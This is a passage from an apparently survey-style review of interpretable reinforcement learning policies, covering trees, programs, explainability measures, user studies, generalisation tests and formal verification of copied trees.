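Much of this reliability comes from the starting point. PROPEL began with the slow but safe hand-written controller, whereas NDPS and VIPER had only the network. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from the network instead, it also failed on several tracks. Training accounts for the gain in speed over the hand-written controller, and cut the lap time on G-Track by about three quarters.

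### Translating the network exactly

Orfanos and Lelis avoid imitation by translating a small ReLU network exactly into if-then-else rules, which form an oblique tree. In their example with three hidden units and inputs (0.5, −0.5), only the third unit is active. It outputs $x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 1.2$, which the network multiplies by 1.2 before adding 1.4. The leaf for this combination of active and inactive units therefore contains the rule $1.2x_1 - 0.12x_2 + 2.84$, which gives 3.5, the same as the network's output.

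Any loss in performance from making the policy readable therefore arises in training, because the actor has to be tiny for its tree to be readable. Ten hidden units already give a tree with up to 1,024 leaves. Orfanos and Lelis report that their policies were at least competitive with those of earlier program-learning methods on all the control problems they tried, and often far better.

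## Measuring explainability against performance

Most of the papers so far measure return but not explainability, for which they only name the policy class or count leaves, nodes or parameters. The leaf-count sweep for DTPO and the ICCT experiments with different numbers of leaves and features both plot return against such a count. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a tree's depth and the number of features in its leaves relate to interpretability. Ringer and Tokic, who counted leaves, call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

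Limits on size are often guesses too. The bachelor's thesis *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (Polenciuc, 2025) calls trees with up to 8 leaves "fully human-auditable" and those with up to 32 "cognitively tractable", without testing either limit on readers.

Counts are also a poor way to compare different classes of policy. The linear MountainCar rule contains only nine numbers, while a full tree of depth 7 has 127 thresholds, yet the rule takes more work to follow by hand. Working out one action takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons with the rule, but only seven comparisons with the tree.

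### Run time and size in place of a reader

In the study that produced the MountainCar rule, Kohler and colleagues started from Lipton's two senses of simulatability and tried to measure both without human readers. They used the time a computer takes to work out one action as a measure of the effort that step requires, and the policy's size in bytes as a measure of the effort of reading the whole policy.

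Both numbers depend on how the policy is written. A network usually runs through a library that multiplies whole arrays at once, while a set of logical rules may run one line at a time, so any difference in speed would mostly reflect the software. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy before measuring it, rewriting it as plain Python in which each line does arithmetic on single numbers instead of arrays, as in the three lines of the MountainCar rule. They ran all the programs on the same type of processor.

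The measures depended on a policy's complexity only after unfolding. Before that, policies of the same class got nearly the same values whether they had few parameters or many, because the library hides the computation.

Size in bytes and operations per action can rank policies in opposite orders. By a rough count, the unfolded MountainCar rule is 250 bytes long and the full tree of depth 7 is 13,000, but the tree needs half as many operations per action. About two thirds of the tree's bytes are spaces, because each nested test in the Python code is indented four more spaces, so size in bytes exaggerates how much there is to read in a deep tree.

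### 40,000 copied policies

Kohler and colleagues applied these measures to about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks. Eight are classic control tasks such as CartPole and LunarLander, four are simulated robots, and four are Atari games with a list of objects in place of the screen image. The policies belong to 15 classes in four families:

- linear rules
- trees that test one feature per node, in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes
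- oblique trees in the same five sizes
- networks with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units each

Kohler and colleagues trained every policy to imitate an already trained network from a public collection, using behaviour cloning, DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of DAgger. For each task, they picked the highest-scoring policy of each class and ran it for 100 new episodes, so that a lucky score during selection would not count.

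No policy class was best on every task. On LunarLander, a small network gave the best combination of return and simplicity under either of the two measures, while on Pong a tree gave the best combination. Networks tended to come closest to their experts on the classic control tasks, and trees on the Atari games.

The experiments in *ReShap* show a similar reversal. On Ms. Pac-Man, a tree kept almost all of a PPO network's return, while logistic regression, a linear rule with a softmax, kept 74%. On LunarLander, the tree kept 82% and logistic regression 99%.

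The networks in Kohler and colleagues' study are much smaller than those researchers usually call unreadable. For LunarLander, a network with two layers of four units has 76 parameters, and the largest network they tested has 484. The oblique tree trained with DTSemNet for the same task has 279. A reader therefore can't infer much about a policy's size from whether it is a tree or a network.

On LunarLander, policies could be made simpler up to a point without reducing return, but return fell beyond that. On Pong, only the simpler policies solved the game, defined as scoring 14 out of 21. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity acts as regularisation, meaning that it keeps a policy from fitting accidental details of its training data. A more complex class of policies can usually represent a wider range of behaviour, so its failure on Pong probably came from the copying process.

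None of the policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs and 18 actions, although the network they copied did. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretable policies are hard to compute for tasks with many inputs. The evidence is weak, however, because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, roughly 100 per game, compared with more than 4,000 for each classic control task.

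### Which tasks allow simple policies

Kohler and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict a policy's run time and size from seven facts about its task. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the percentage each fact contributed to the predictions.

| Fact about the task | Run time | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 80.9 | 35.5 |
| Length of the expert's episodes | 11.4 | 9.3 |
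| Return of a random policy | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Expert's return | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Return that counts as solving the task | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Number of actions | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Expert's margin over the solving return | 1.2 | 17.4 |

The number of inputs is the best predictor of both measures. For run time, this is partly because a linear rule, an oblique tree and a network all read every input to choose an action, so they take longer with 180 inputs than with 8, however easy the task is. A tree that tests one feature at a time can choose an action without reading most of them. With only 16 tasks, the forest may also be using the number of inputs to identify individual tasks, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

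The last row suggests that tasks the expert solves by a wide margin differ in how large a policy they need. Kohler and colleagues take a wide margin as a sign that a task is easy.

### What copied policies say about training

These results are better evidence of what a class can represent than of what a policy gradient would find in it. If a copied tree of a certain size solves Pong, then a good tree of that size exists and the representation loss is small. Direct training might still fail to find it, as DTPO failed to find the good small trees on Pendulum.

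A failed copy is weaker evidence, because a better policy of the same size may exist, as it did for VIPER's tic-tac-toe tree. The curves of return against simplicity therefore give only a lower bound on the best return each class can achieve. They also show the best of many attempts, so someone who trains a single policy should expect a lower return.

Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures do not depend on how a policy was trained, so researchers could plot the same curves for policies trained directly. Those curves would show the optimisation loss at each level of simplicity, which the curves for copied policies cannot show.

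The measures have other gaps. Kohler and colleagues did not study sparse policies, although removing most of the weights from a linear rule would make it much quicker to work through. Programs with loops are also hard to measure, because their unfolded length can change from one state to the next. Long episodes are more tiring to follow, since an operator may have to work through the policy at every step. However, the trade-offs stayed the same when Kohler and colleagues added up the run time over whole episodes.

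### Time to verify a policy

Another automatic measure is the time software needs to prove something about a policy. Kohler and colleagues give the example of LunarLander, where an engineer might ask whether the policy pushes the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. A solver either finds such a state or proves that none exists.

Writing useful questions that cover every risk is an open problem, so Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random ones for each task. Each question specified a range of states and a range of actions. They timed only the questions for which the solver proved that no state in the first range leads to an action in the second, since this is the answer an engineer hopes for. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler, whether simplicity was measured by run time or size.

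The test included only neural networks. Trees need different verification software, so their verification times would not be comparable. The result supports using run time and size to rank networks by how easy they are to verify, but it does not show whether a tree is easier to verify than a network with the same run time.

### People tracing policies by hand

Silva and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 15 people. Each received three policies for CartPole: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. The tree and the rule list were converted policies from the paper's main experiments. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

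Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network, and finished them significantly faster. Silva and colleagues report test statistics from which one can calculate the size of these effects. Leaving aside differences between participants, the type of policy accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings. For completion time, participants' agreement on which policies were faster is 0.87, on a scale where 1 means that everyone had the same order.

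These are large effects, but the comparison is unusual. Silva and colleagues simplified the network by making its weights binary and removing its activation functions, to make the calculation less frustrating. Without activation functions, a network of any depth computes a linear function of its inputs. The study therefore compares trees with a linear policy spread over several layers, which takes more work to calculate than the same policy written as a single weighted sum. Participants saw the full network after the questionnaire and consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

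Silva and colleagues also give no accuracy scores. CartPole has only two actions, so a participant who guesses can answer quickly and still be right about half the time. The times alone do not show that participants followed the tree correctly.

Paleja and colleagues measured accuracy as well, with 34 participants (19 women and 15 men, average age 25). They compared three ways of presenting a driving policy: an ICCT drawn as a tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph of text, and a neural network. The paragraph lists each leaf's conditions and resulting action, for readers who are not used to tree diagrams.

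Participants calculated each policy's output for three inputs. Every output had two parts, acceleration and lane changing, so the maximum score was six. Participants worked with either the multi-lane ring or Interstate 94, and only some saw a picture of the traffic situation.

On Interstate 94, people calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 in each case). Results on the multi-lane ring followed the same pattern. Paleja and colleagues report significance levels but not effect sizes, so we can't tell how many more answers people got right with the tree.

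Some of their other predictions failed. They expected people to get better at reading trees with practice, but people were fastest and most accurate on the first question. People may have got tired, or the first question may have been easier because it came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars. The picture of the traffic did not help either, as accuracy and ratings were slightly lower with it.

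The study also found no significant difference between the tree and the paragraph, which is a small piece of evidence about Kohler and colleagues' measures. A paragraph for a tree with four leaves repeats the shared conditions, so it states eight conditions while the tree has only three tests. People apparently did about as well with the longer text. That makes sense if how hard it is to work out a single action depends on the length of one path and not on the size of the whole policy. However, the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

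### User studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have more participants but weaker designs. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. They used a small decision tree to work out the agent's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *ReShap*, which shares two authors with that paper, describes the same procedure with 50 people.

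Neither study gave participants another kind of policy to read, so the results do not show whether the tree was easier to follow. A high trust rating is also hard to interpret on its own, because people may trust a bad policy just as much.

Both studies also used unnamed features, so a participant could answer correctly by comparing two numbers, without knowing why Ms. Pac-Man turned left.

Participants in the 2026 study probably read the tree from Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, although *ReShap* says that the questions were based on its own. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which Qian and Zhao's tree tests with thresholds on the same scale. The Ms. Pac-Man tree described in *ReShap* starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81. The trees printed in *ReShap* are also cut to a depth of 3 for legibility, while the returns it reports come from the full trees.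 Its measurements of explainability and performance therefore come from different policies, but a trade-off curve needs both to come from the same one.

Both papers also report how often the readable policy agrees with the original network, but this agreement is again a poor guide to return. Qian and Zhao found that logistic regression matched PPO's actions in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man states but scored poorly. In Road Runner, another Atari game, a tree agreed with its DQN in only 54.7% of states but earned a higher return than the DQN. On LunarLander in *ReShap*, a tree agreed with a DQN 78% of the time and earned 46% of its return, while logistic regression agreed 73% of the time and earned 198%.

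### Do run time and size match what readers can do?

The studies so far point in the expected direction. People work through small trees faster than networks, and small trees also run faster once unfolded. Kohler and colleagues cite older user studies of classification models in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, and their own run-time results are consistent with this.

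However, networks could score better than trees with a similar number of parameters when policies were measured by size. Kohler and colleagues also count this as support for the method, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree. If either result would have confirmed the method, the agreement is weak evidence for it. A stronger test would be to ask people to read policies of many sizes and check whether their reading times and errors rise with the policies' run time and size in bytes. None of these studies did this.

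Run time is probably only a loose measure of how hard a policy is to work through by hand. In unfolded Python, a multiplication takes about as long as a comparison because most of the time goes to interpreter overhead. A person needs perhaps ten seconds to multiply two decimals and one second to compare them. At that rate, the seven comparisons in the depth-7 MountainCar tree take seven seconds, and the multiplications in the linear rule take a minute. Run time would therefore understate how much easier the tree is to follow by hand.

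Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean, so a test on an unnamed feature counts the same as a test on a velocity. This matters most when comparing policies that use named features with policies whose inputs come from a neural network.

A short policy can also behave in ways its reader does not expect. Polenciuc trained trees on recorded data, with the agent's target return as an extra input. Changing this target altered the trees' behaviour unpredictably, even though every test in them was visible.

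None of the user studies compared small trees with large ones, so we don't know from them whether people can understand trees with 50 or more nodes, the average size of SYMPOL's trees on its first five tasks. A study could test this by asking whether the policy ever pushes left while the car is rolling right, because readers would have to check every relevant branch. Asking them to trace single actions would not be enough, because each action follows only one short path through the tree.

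Most of the policy classes have not been tested on people. The studies covered small hard trees, rule lists and ICCTs, but not oblique trees, soft trees, programs with several controllers or sparse formulas. The participants did not include doctors, traffic engineers or other specialists who might have to approve a policy. Participants had to reproduce a policy's output, which is different from finding a mistake in the policy or deciding whether to use it.

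### Language models as readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced human readers with GPT-4. One copy of the model reads a program and explains it in everyday language. Another copy gets only the explanation and tries to write the program again. If the new program behaves like the original, the explanation must have captured what the original does. The score for a set of $n$ programs is

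$$\text{LINT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi} B\big(\pi,\ \text{rebuild}(\text{explain}(\pi))\big),$$

where $B$ measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 to 1. For each program, the model makes five attempts to rebuild it, and the best one counts.

If an explanation could repeat the program line by line, even a neural network would get a perfect score, because the explanation could list its weights. The model is therefore instructed to give a high-level explanation without programming jargon, and a third copy of the model checks for jargon.

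To test the score, Bashir and colleagues compared ordinary C programs with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. The programs performed ten simple tasks, such as sorting a list or calculating a square root. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs correctly and none of the contest entries.

Bashir and colleagues then used 20 policies that a self-play search had generated for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, trains units and attacks the opponent. To make them harder to read, they added lines that don't affect the policies' behaviour. The table compares each rebuilt program with its original. The last row is a control that compares the original with another program picked at random from the 20.

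| Program | Same action chosen | Same match result | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.133 |
| With 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.272 |
| With 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.418 |
| Random other program | 0.733 | 0.615 | 0.418 |

With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was no closer to the original than a random one. The trend was the same but weaker for ten policies written by people in Java, where the share of matching actions fell from 0.98 to 0.92 with 38 useless lines and to 0.85 with 71.

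Adding useless lines also makes a program longer, so size in bytes would have ranked these versions in the same order. The contest entries are a better test of what a language model adds. In one example, the ordinary program for listing the subsets of a group of items takes 13 lines and the unreadable one takes four. The unreadable version would count as easier by size in bytes, but GPT-4 could not explain it clearly enough to rebuild it from the explanation.

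Bashir and colleagues did not compare the scores with human readers, and they say user studies should remain the gold standard. A language model may have more relevant knowledge than the policy's users, for instance if its training data covers strategy games in depth and the user is a beginner. It may also have less, if the program is in an unfamiliar language. Bashir and colleagues warn against using the score as a training objective, because the system might then learn to produce explanations that help the other copy of the model but mean nothing to a person. Kohler and colleagues add that querying a language model is too slow for experiments with tens of thousands of policies.

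The score also depends on which model reads the programs. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, and a stronger one might easily rebuild the padded programs, or even the contest entries. The scores would then go up even though the programs were no easier for people to read.

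## Generalisation, error detection and verification

Nearly all the returns reported so far come from the tasks on which the policies trained. They don't measure whether a readable policy serves its main purposes, which are to let people find its mistakes before they use it, rely on it when conditions change, and prove that it is safe.

### A tree that follows the wall

SYMPOL's trees did almost as well as the network on the lava strips task. But the goal in this task is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves, so an agent can earn a high return without learning to look for the goal.

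Marton and colleagues read one of the trained trees. Each node tests whether a certain object is on one of the squares the agent can see. Together, the tests stop the agent from stepping into lava and keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall. Nothing in the tree steers the agent around lava or towards the goal, but following the wall happens to lead to the goal in this layout.

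They then put the goal and the lava in random places, and the agent got stuck. Neural policies trained on the fixed layout failed in the same way. With a new tree retrained on random layouts, the agent avoided lava and walls, recognised the goal and walked into it.

Random layouts would have exposed the failure in a network too, and retraining on them doesn't require a readable policy. The tree's advantage was that its rules showed the cause, and therefore which test to run. But the task's designers built it to test for this kind of failure, so Marton and colleagues had a good idea of what to look for. The wildfire tree has a similar visible limit. It never selects a move south or east, so it would probably fail if the fires spread the other way.

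Marton and colleagues argue that distilled trees are less suitable for finding such faults, because a tree may differ from the network it copies. This objection holds only if the network still chooses the actions, but the distilled trees performed well enough on this task to replace it.

### A Pong agent that watches its opponent

A better-known fault became visible in a distilled tree. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents called SCoBots to play Atari games from a list of objects. Hand-written functions turn the list into named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. The researchers trained a small network on these quantities with PPO, then used VIPER to distil the network into a tree.

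When Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's path for one moment in a game of Pong, they found that it selected the action using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

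To confirm this, they made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The tree's performance fell to the level of random play, and so did that of an ordinary network that plays from the screen image. A post-hoc explanation of the network had not revealed the problem. It highlighted the ball and both paddles as important, which looks sensible, but it could not show how the network used them.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the fault. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent. On the normal game it averaged 17.5 points out of 21, compared with 17.2 for the faulty agent and 16.4 for the network, so removing the shortcut did not reduce performance.

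Anyone watching an agent play can spot some faults without a readable policy. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the agent stayed at the bottom punching monkeys because this earned more points. Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for progress towards the baby. A similar addition in a skiing game caused a new fault. The agent was supposed to ski between pairs of flags, but a reward based on its distance from them taught it to stop there. Adding a reward for speed got it moving again.

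### How often would a reader miss the fault?

These cases are not enough to answer that question, because researchers can only report the faults they find. The user studies described earlier don't help either, because participants only had to reproduce a policy's actions.

In a proper test, researchers would plant known faults in some policies and leave others unchanged. Readers who didn't know which policies had been altered would look for problems, and the researchers would count the missed faults and false alarms.

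The size of a tree probably matters a great deal for finding errors in it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes large VIPER trees as too deep for people to work through. A reader can still check a few paths, as in the Pong case, and find a fault that affects most of the game, but a fault in one rarely visited branch would be easy to miss.

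### Do readable policies transfer better?

A short program or a small tree can use only a few inputs, so it has fewer chances to depend on a coincidence in the training task. This is a plausible reason to expect readable policies to work better in new conditions, but the wall-following tree and the Pong tree did not.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this more widely by changing Atari games, mostly in ways that make them easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they made all the cars stand still. People who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13 out of 15 games. Every type of trained agent did worse overall.

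The SCoBots trees had the smallest drop, about 20% overall, partly because they used object lists, which make colour changes almost harmless. The trees and the other agents that used object lists still lost a lot of return on most gameplay changes.

Several papers on programmatic policies have reported a much larger advantage. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined experiments from four of these papers and trained the neural policies differently.

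#### Racing cars

One of the experiments used the racing simulator TORCS. Networks were faster than NDPS's programs on the tracks they trained on, but they crashed on new tracks while the programs finished. The reward at each moment was

$$\beta\,V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The original experiment used $\beta = 1$, and Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the formula simplifies to $V(\beta - |d|)$. At $d = 0.6$, driving faster raises the reward if $\beta = 1$ but lowers it if $\beta = 0.5$, so the second network learns to be more careful.

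The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column counts only networks that had learned to finish the training track above.

| Track | Program | Network, $\beta = 1$ | Network, $\beta = 0.5$ | Careful networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
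| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the careful networks that learned their training track also transferred, but only 13 of 30 learned G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. One can discard the failed networks before trying a new track, which makes the low success rate less of a problem.

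Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs transferred only because they drove slowly, and that better-optimised programs would crash too. If so, the slow driving that lowered the programs' return on the training track also kept them safe on other tracks. The Aalborg results fit this explanation a little less well, because the careful networks were 14 seconds faster there than the program and still finished both new tracks.

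#### Larger grids

In the next experiment, agents learned to steer the Karel robot on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and were then tested on the same tasks on 100×100 grids. The programs came from LEAPS, which searches for programs with a high return without using a policy gradient. The table shows the return on the large grids, where 1 is a complete success.

| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with memory | Simple network |
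|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Top-off | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Rajabpour and colleagues added the simple network. It receives the squares next to the robot, as the programs do, and also the robot's last action. The last action matters on the stairs, because the surroundings look the same on the way up and on the way down. The network with memory could have learned to tell the two directions apart without this extra input, but it is harder to train and often failed even on the small grids.

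The simple network did at least as well as the programs on every task. In the maze, an agent that sees only nearby squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, and this policy transfers to mazes of any size. Wall-following was the fault in SYMPOL's tree, however, and it can still fail when the goal moves.

#### Tight parking spaces

In the last experiment, a car has to leave a parking space between two other cars. The test spaces are tighter than the training spaces. The programs solved 26% of the training starts and 16% of the test starts, while neural policies trained with DQN solved 86% and 18%.

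The networks did slightly better on average in the tight spaces, but the programs were more consistent. Only two of the 30 programs solved all 100 training starts, and both also solved all 100 test starts. Six of the 15 networks solved every training start, but none of them solved every test start. Two successful programs are too few to show that programs generalise more reliably than networks.

Much of the programs' reported advantage came from using fewer inputs and driving more slowly, which a network can also do. None of these programs was trained by applying a policy gradient to the program itself. NDPS derives a program by copying a network, LEAPS searches for one, and the parking method fits programs to good sequences of actions. Any advantage in transfer therefore doesn't depend on training the program directly.

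### A maze that requires a list of places to visit

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to transfer better on tasks that require a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks struggle to learn. Their example is a maze with few walls, where the agent sees only nearby squares and has to find the shortest path to a goal. Following a wall no longer works, so the agent has to remember where it has been.

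A network with memory, trained with PPO on 20×20 mazes, had an average return of 0.09. A program produced by FunSearch scored 1.00 on those mazes and on 100×100 mazes. FunSearch uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best ones. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that stores the squares to explore next in a queue.

This is weak evidence about transfer, because the network never learned the small maze. Breadth-first search is also in every algorithms textbook, so it was almost certainly in the language model's training data. The algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, which a robot in a real maze can't do. It also needs a queue, which trees and linear rules don't have, so even a clear success would be evidence only about programs with memory.

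### Proofs about copied trees

Good test scores can't rule out a rare failure, but a proof can cover every state in a given range. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER mainly to make such proofs possible, and the table lists what they proved about their trees.

| Task | Property | Size of tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | 31 nodes, before a repair | Under 5 seconds |
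| CartPole, moving right | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 3 nodes | 1.5 seconds |
| CartPole, balancing | The system returns to balance from any state close to it | 3 nodes, with linear rules in the leaves | 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong | Small errors in the inputs don't change the action, at five chosen states | 769 nodes | Under 3 seconds per state |

In simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom, with no opponent. The tree always takes the same action within each leaf, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so each region of states has its own set of linear equations describing one step of the game. The ball starts in the upper half and must return there within 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues wrote out those 40 steps as linear conditions and used a solver to search for a starting state from which the ball does not return. If none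 exists, the paddle never misses, because the same argument applies each time the ball comes back.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, even though the tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests. Adding a condition at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did making the paddle slightly longer. The solver then proved that there were no other failures.

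The network that the tree copied did not have this failure, so distillation may have introduced it. The network may have other failures, which Bastani and colleagues had no way to check for. Direct training avoids faults from copying, but training can also produce faults, so one would still need to run the solver.

The CartPole proofs are narrower. One covers only ten steps, a twentieth of an episode, and both use simplified equations for the pole's motion. The original copied tree, with a perfect return of 200, was not stable, and neither was the network it was copied from. The reward only requires that the pole not fall, so bringing it to rest does not increase the return. For the stability proof, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a conventional controller that uses the equations of motion, so the resulting policy was not model-free.

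The transition rules for Atari Pong were not available, so VIPER's evaluation on that game only measured how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. This distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across the five states tested. For a neural policy, the Reluplex verifier took 12 to 649 seconds per state on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. A tree of 7,967 nodes, trained to copy the policy without VIPER's weighting, took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so smaller trees are faster to check as well as easier to read. These timings date from 2018 and are a poor guide to how long current software needs.

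### A linear-time check for control trees

Paleja and colleagues analysed a similar check for ICCTs, in which an engineer gives a range of inputs and wants to know the range of outputs. Their example is a car that must never accelerate by more than a set amount when a person is within five metres.

Each test in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. The software visits each leaf once, finds where its box overlaps the engineer's range, and calculates the highest and lowest output there. This is easy for a linear rule. For example, the Lunar Lander leaf described earlier sets the main engine to 2.1 times the angle plus 0.2, so for angles between −0.1 and 0.1 the output lies between −0.01 and 0.41.

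The same boxes show how large an input error has to be before the action changes. Take a made-up MountainCar tree:

- If $v > 0$, push right.
- Otherwise, if $x > -0.9$, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

At $x = -0.5$ and $v = -0.02$, the car pushes left. To reach the first leaf, the velocity has to change by just over 0.02. To reach the last, the position has to change by 0.4. The smaller number is the answer, so the car keeps pushing left as long as neither reading is off by more than 0.02. If getting into a box means changing several features, the largest of those changes counts. (The formula that Paleja and colleagues print takes the smallest, which would give 0 here because the first leaf requires no change in position. The correction doesn't affect the running time.)

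The work of verifying a tree grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. A tree with 16 leaves for the multi-lane ring has 15 tests and 66 features, so the product is about 1,000, which is trivial for a computer. This shortcut doesn't apply to oblique trees, because they don't divide the states into boxes. For neural networks, the worst case grows far faster, although Kohler and colleagues found that small networks can be quick to verify.

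The check works for any tree of this form, whether it was trained directly with a policy gradient or trained to copy a network. But it covers only single decisions. A car might obey the limit on acceleration and still hit someone because it was already going too fast. A proof that rules this out has to include how the car moves, as the simplified Pong proof does for its game. Any proof about what happens after the policy acts needs the rules of the environment, even if the policy was trained without them by a model-free method.

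### A proven program as a guard

A readable policy can also protect a neural one without replacing it. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a pendulum that must stay upright. They fitted a linear rule to a trained network:

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the angle and $\omega$ the angular velocity. If the pendulum leans to one side and is still moving that way, both terms push it back.

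To prove the rule safe, their software looks for a function $E$ of the state that is zero or less in every starting state, is above zero in every state where the pendulum has fallen, and never increases from one step to the next under the linear rule. A pendulum that starts with $E$ at or below zero can then never fall. If the software finds no such function, it uses the failed cases to look for a better rule.

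The proof doesn't apply to the network, which may act differently from the rule. Zhu and colleagues therefore predict the next state before each of the network's actions. If the action would take the pendulum outside the region where $E \le 0$, they use the linear rule's action instead. Across their control tasks, this typically added only a few percent to the running time. In the pendulum simulations, the linear rule was never needed.

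For this job the readable policy needs to be safe but doesn't need a high return. Zhu and colleagues expect that linear rules will often be enough, citing the walker from Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments, which could get up from the ground with a linear policy but walked inefficiently. The arrangement loses little return and provides a proof of safety, but the network, which nobody can read, still chooses most of the actions.
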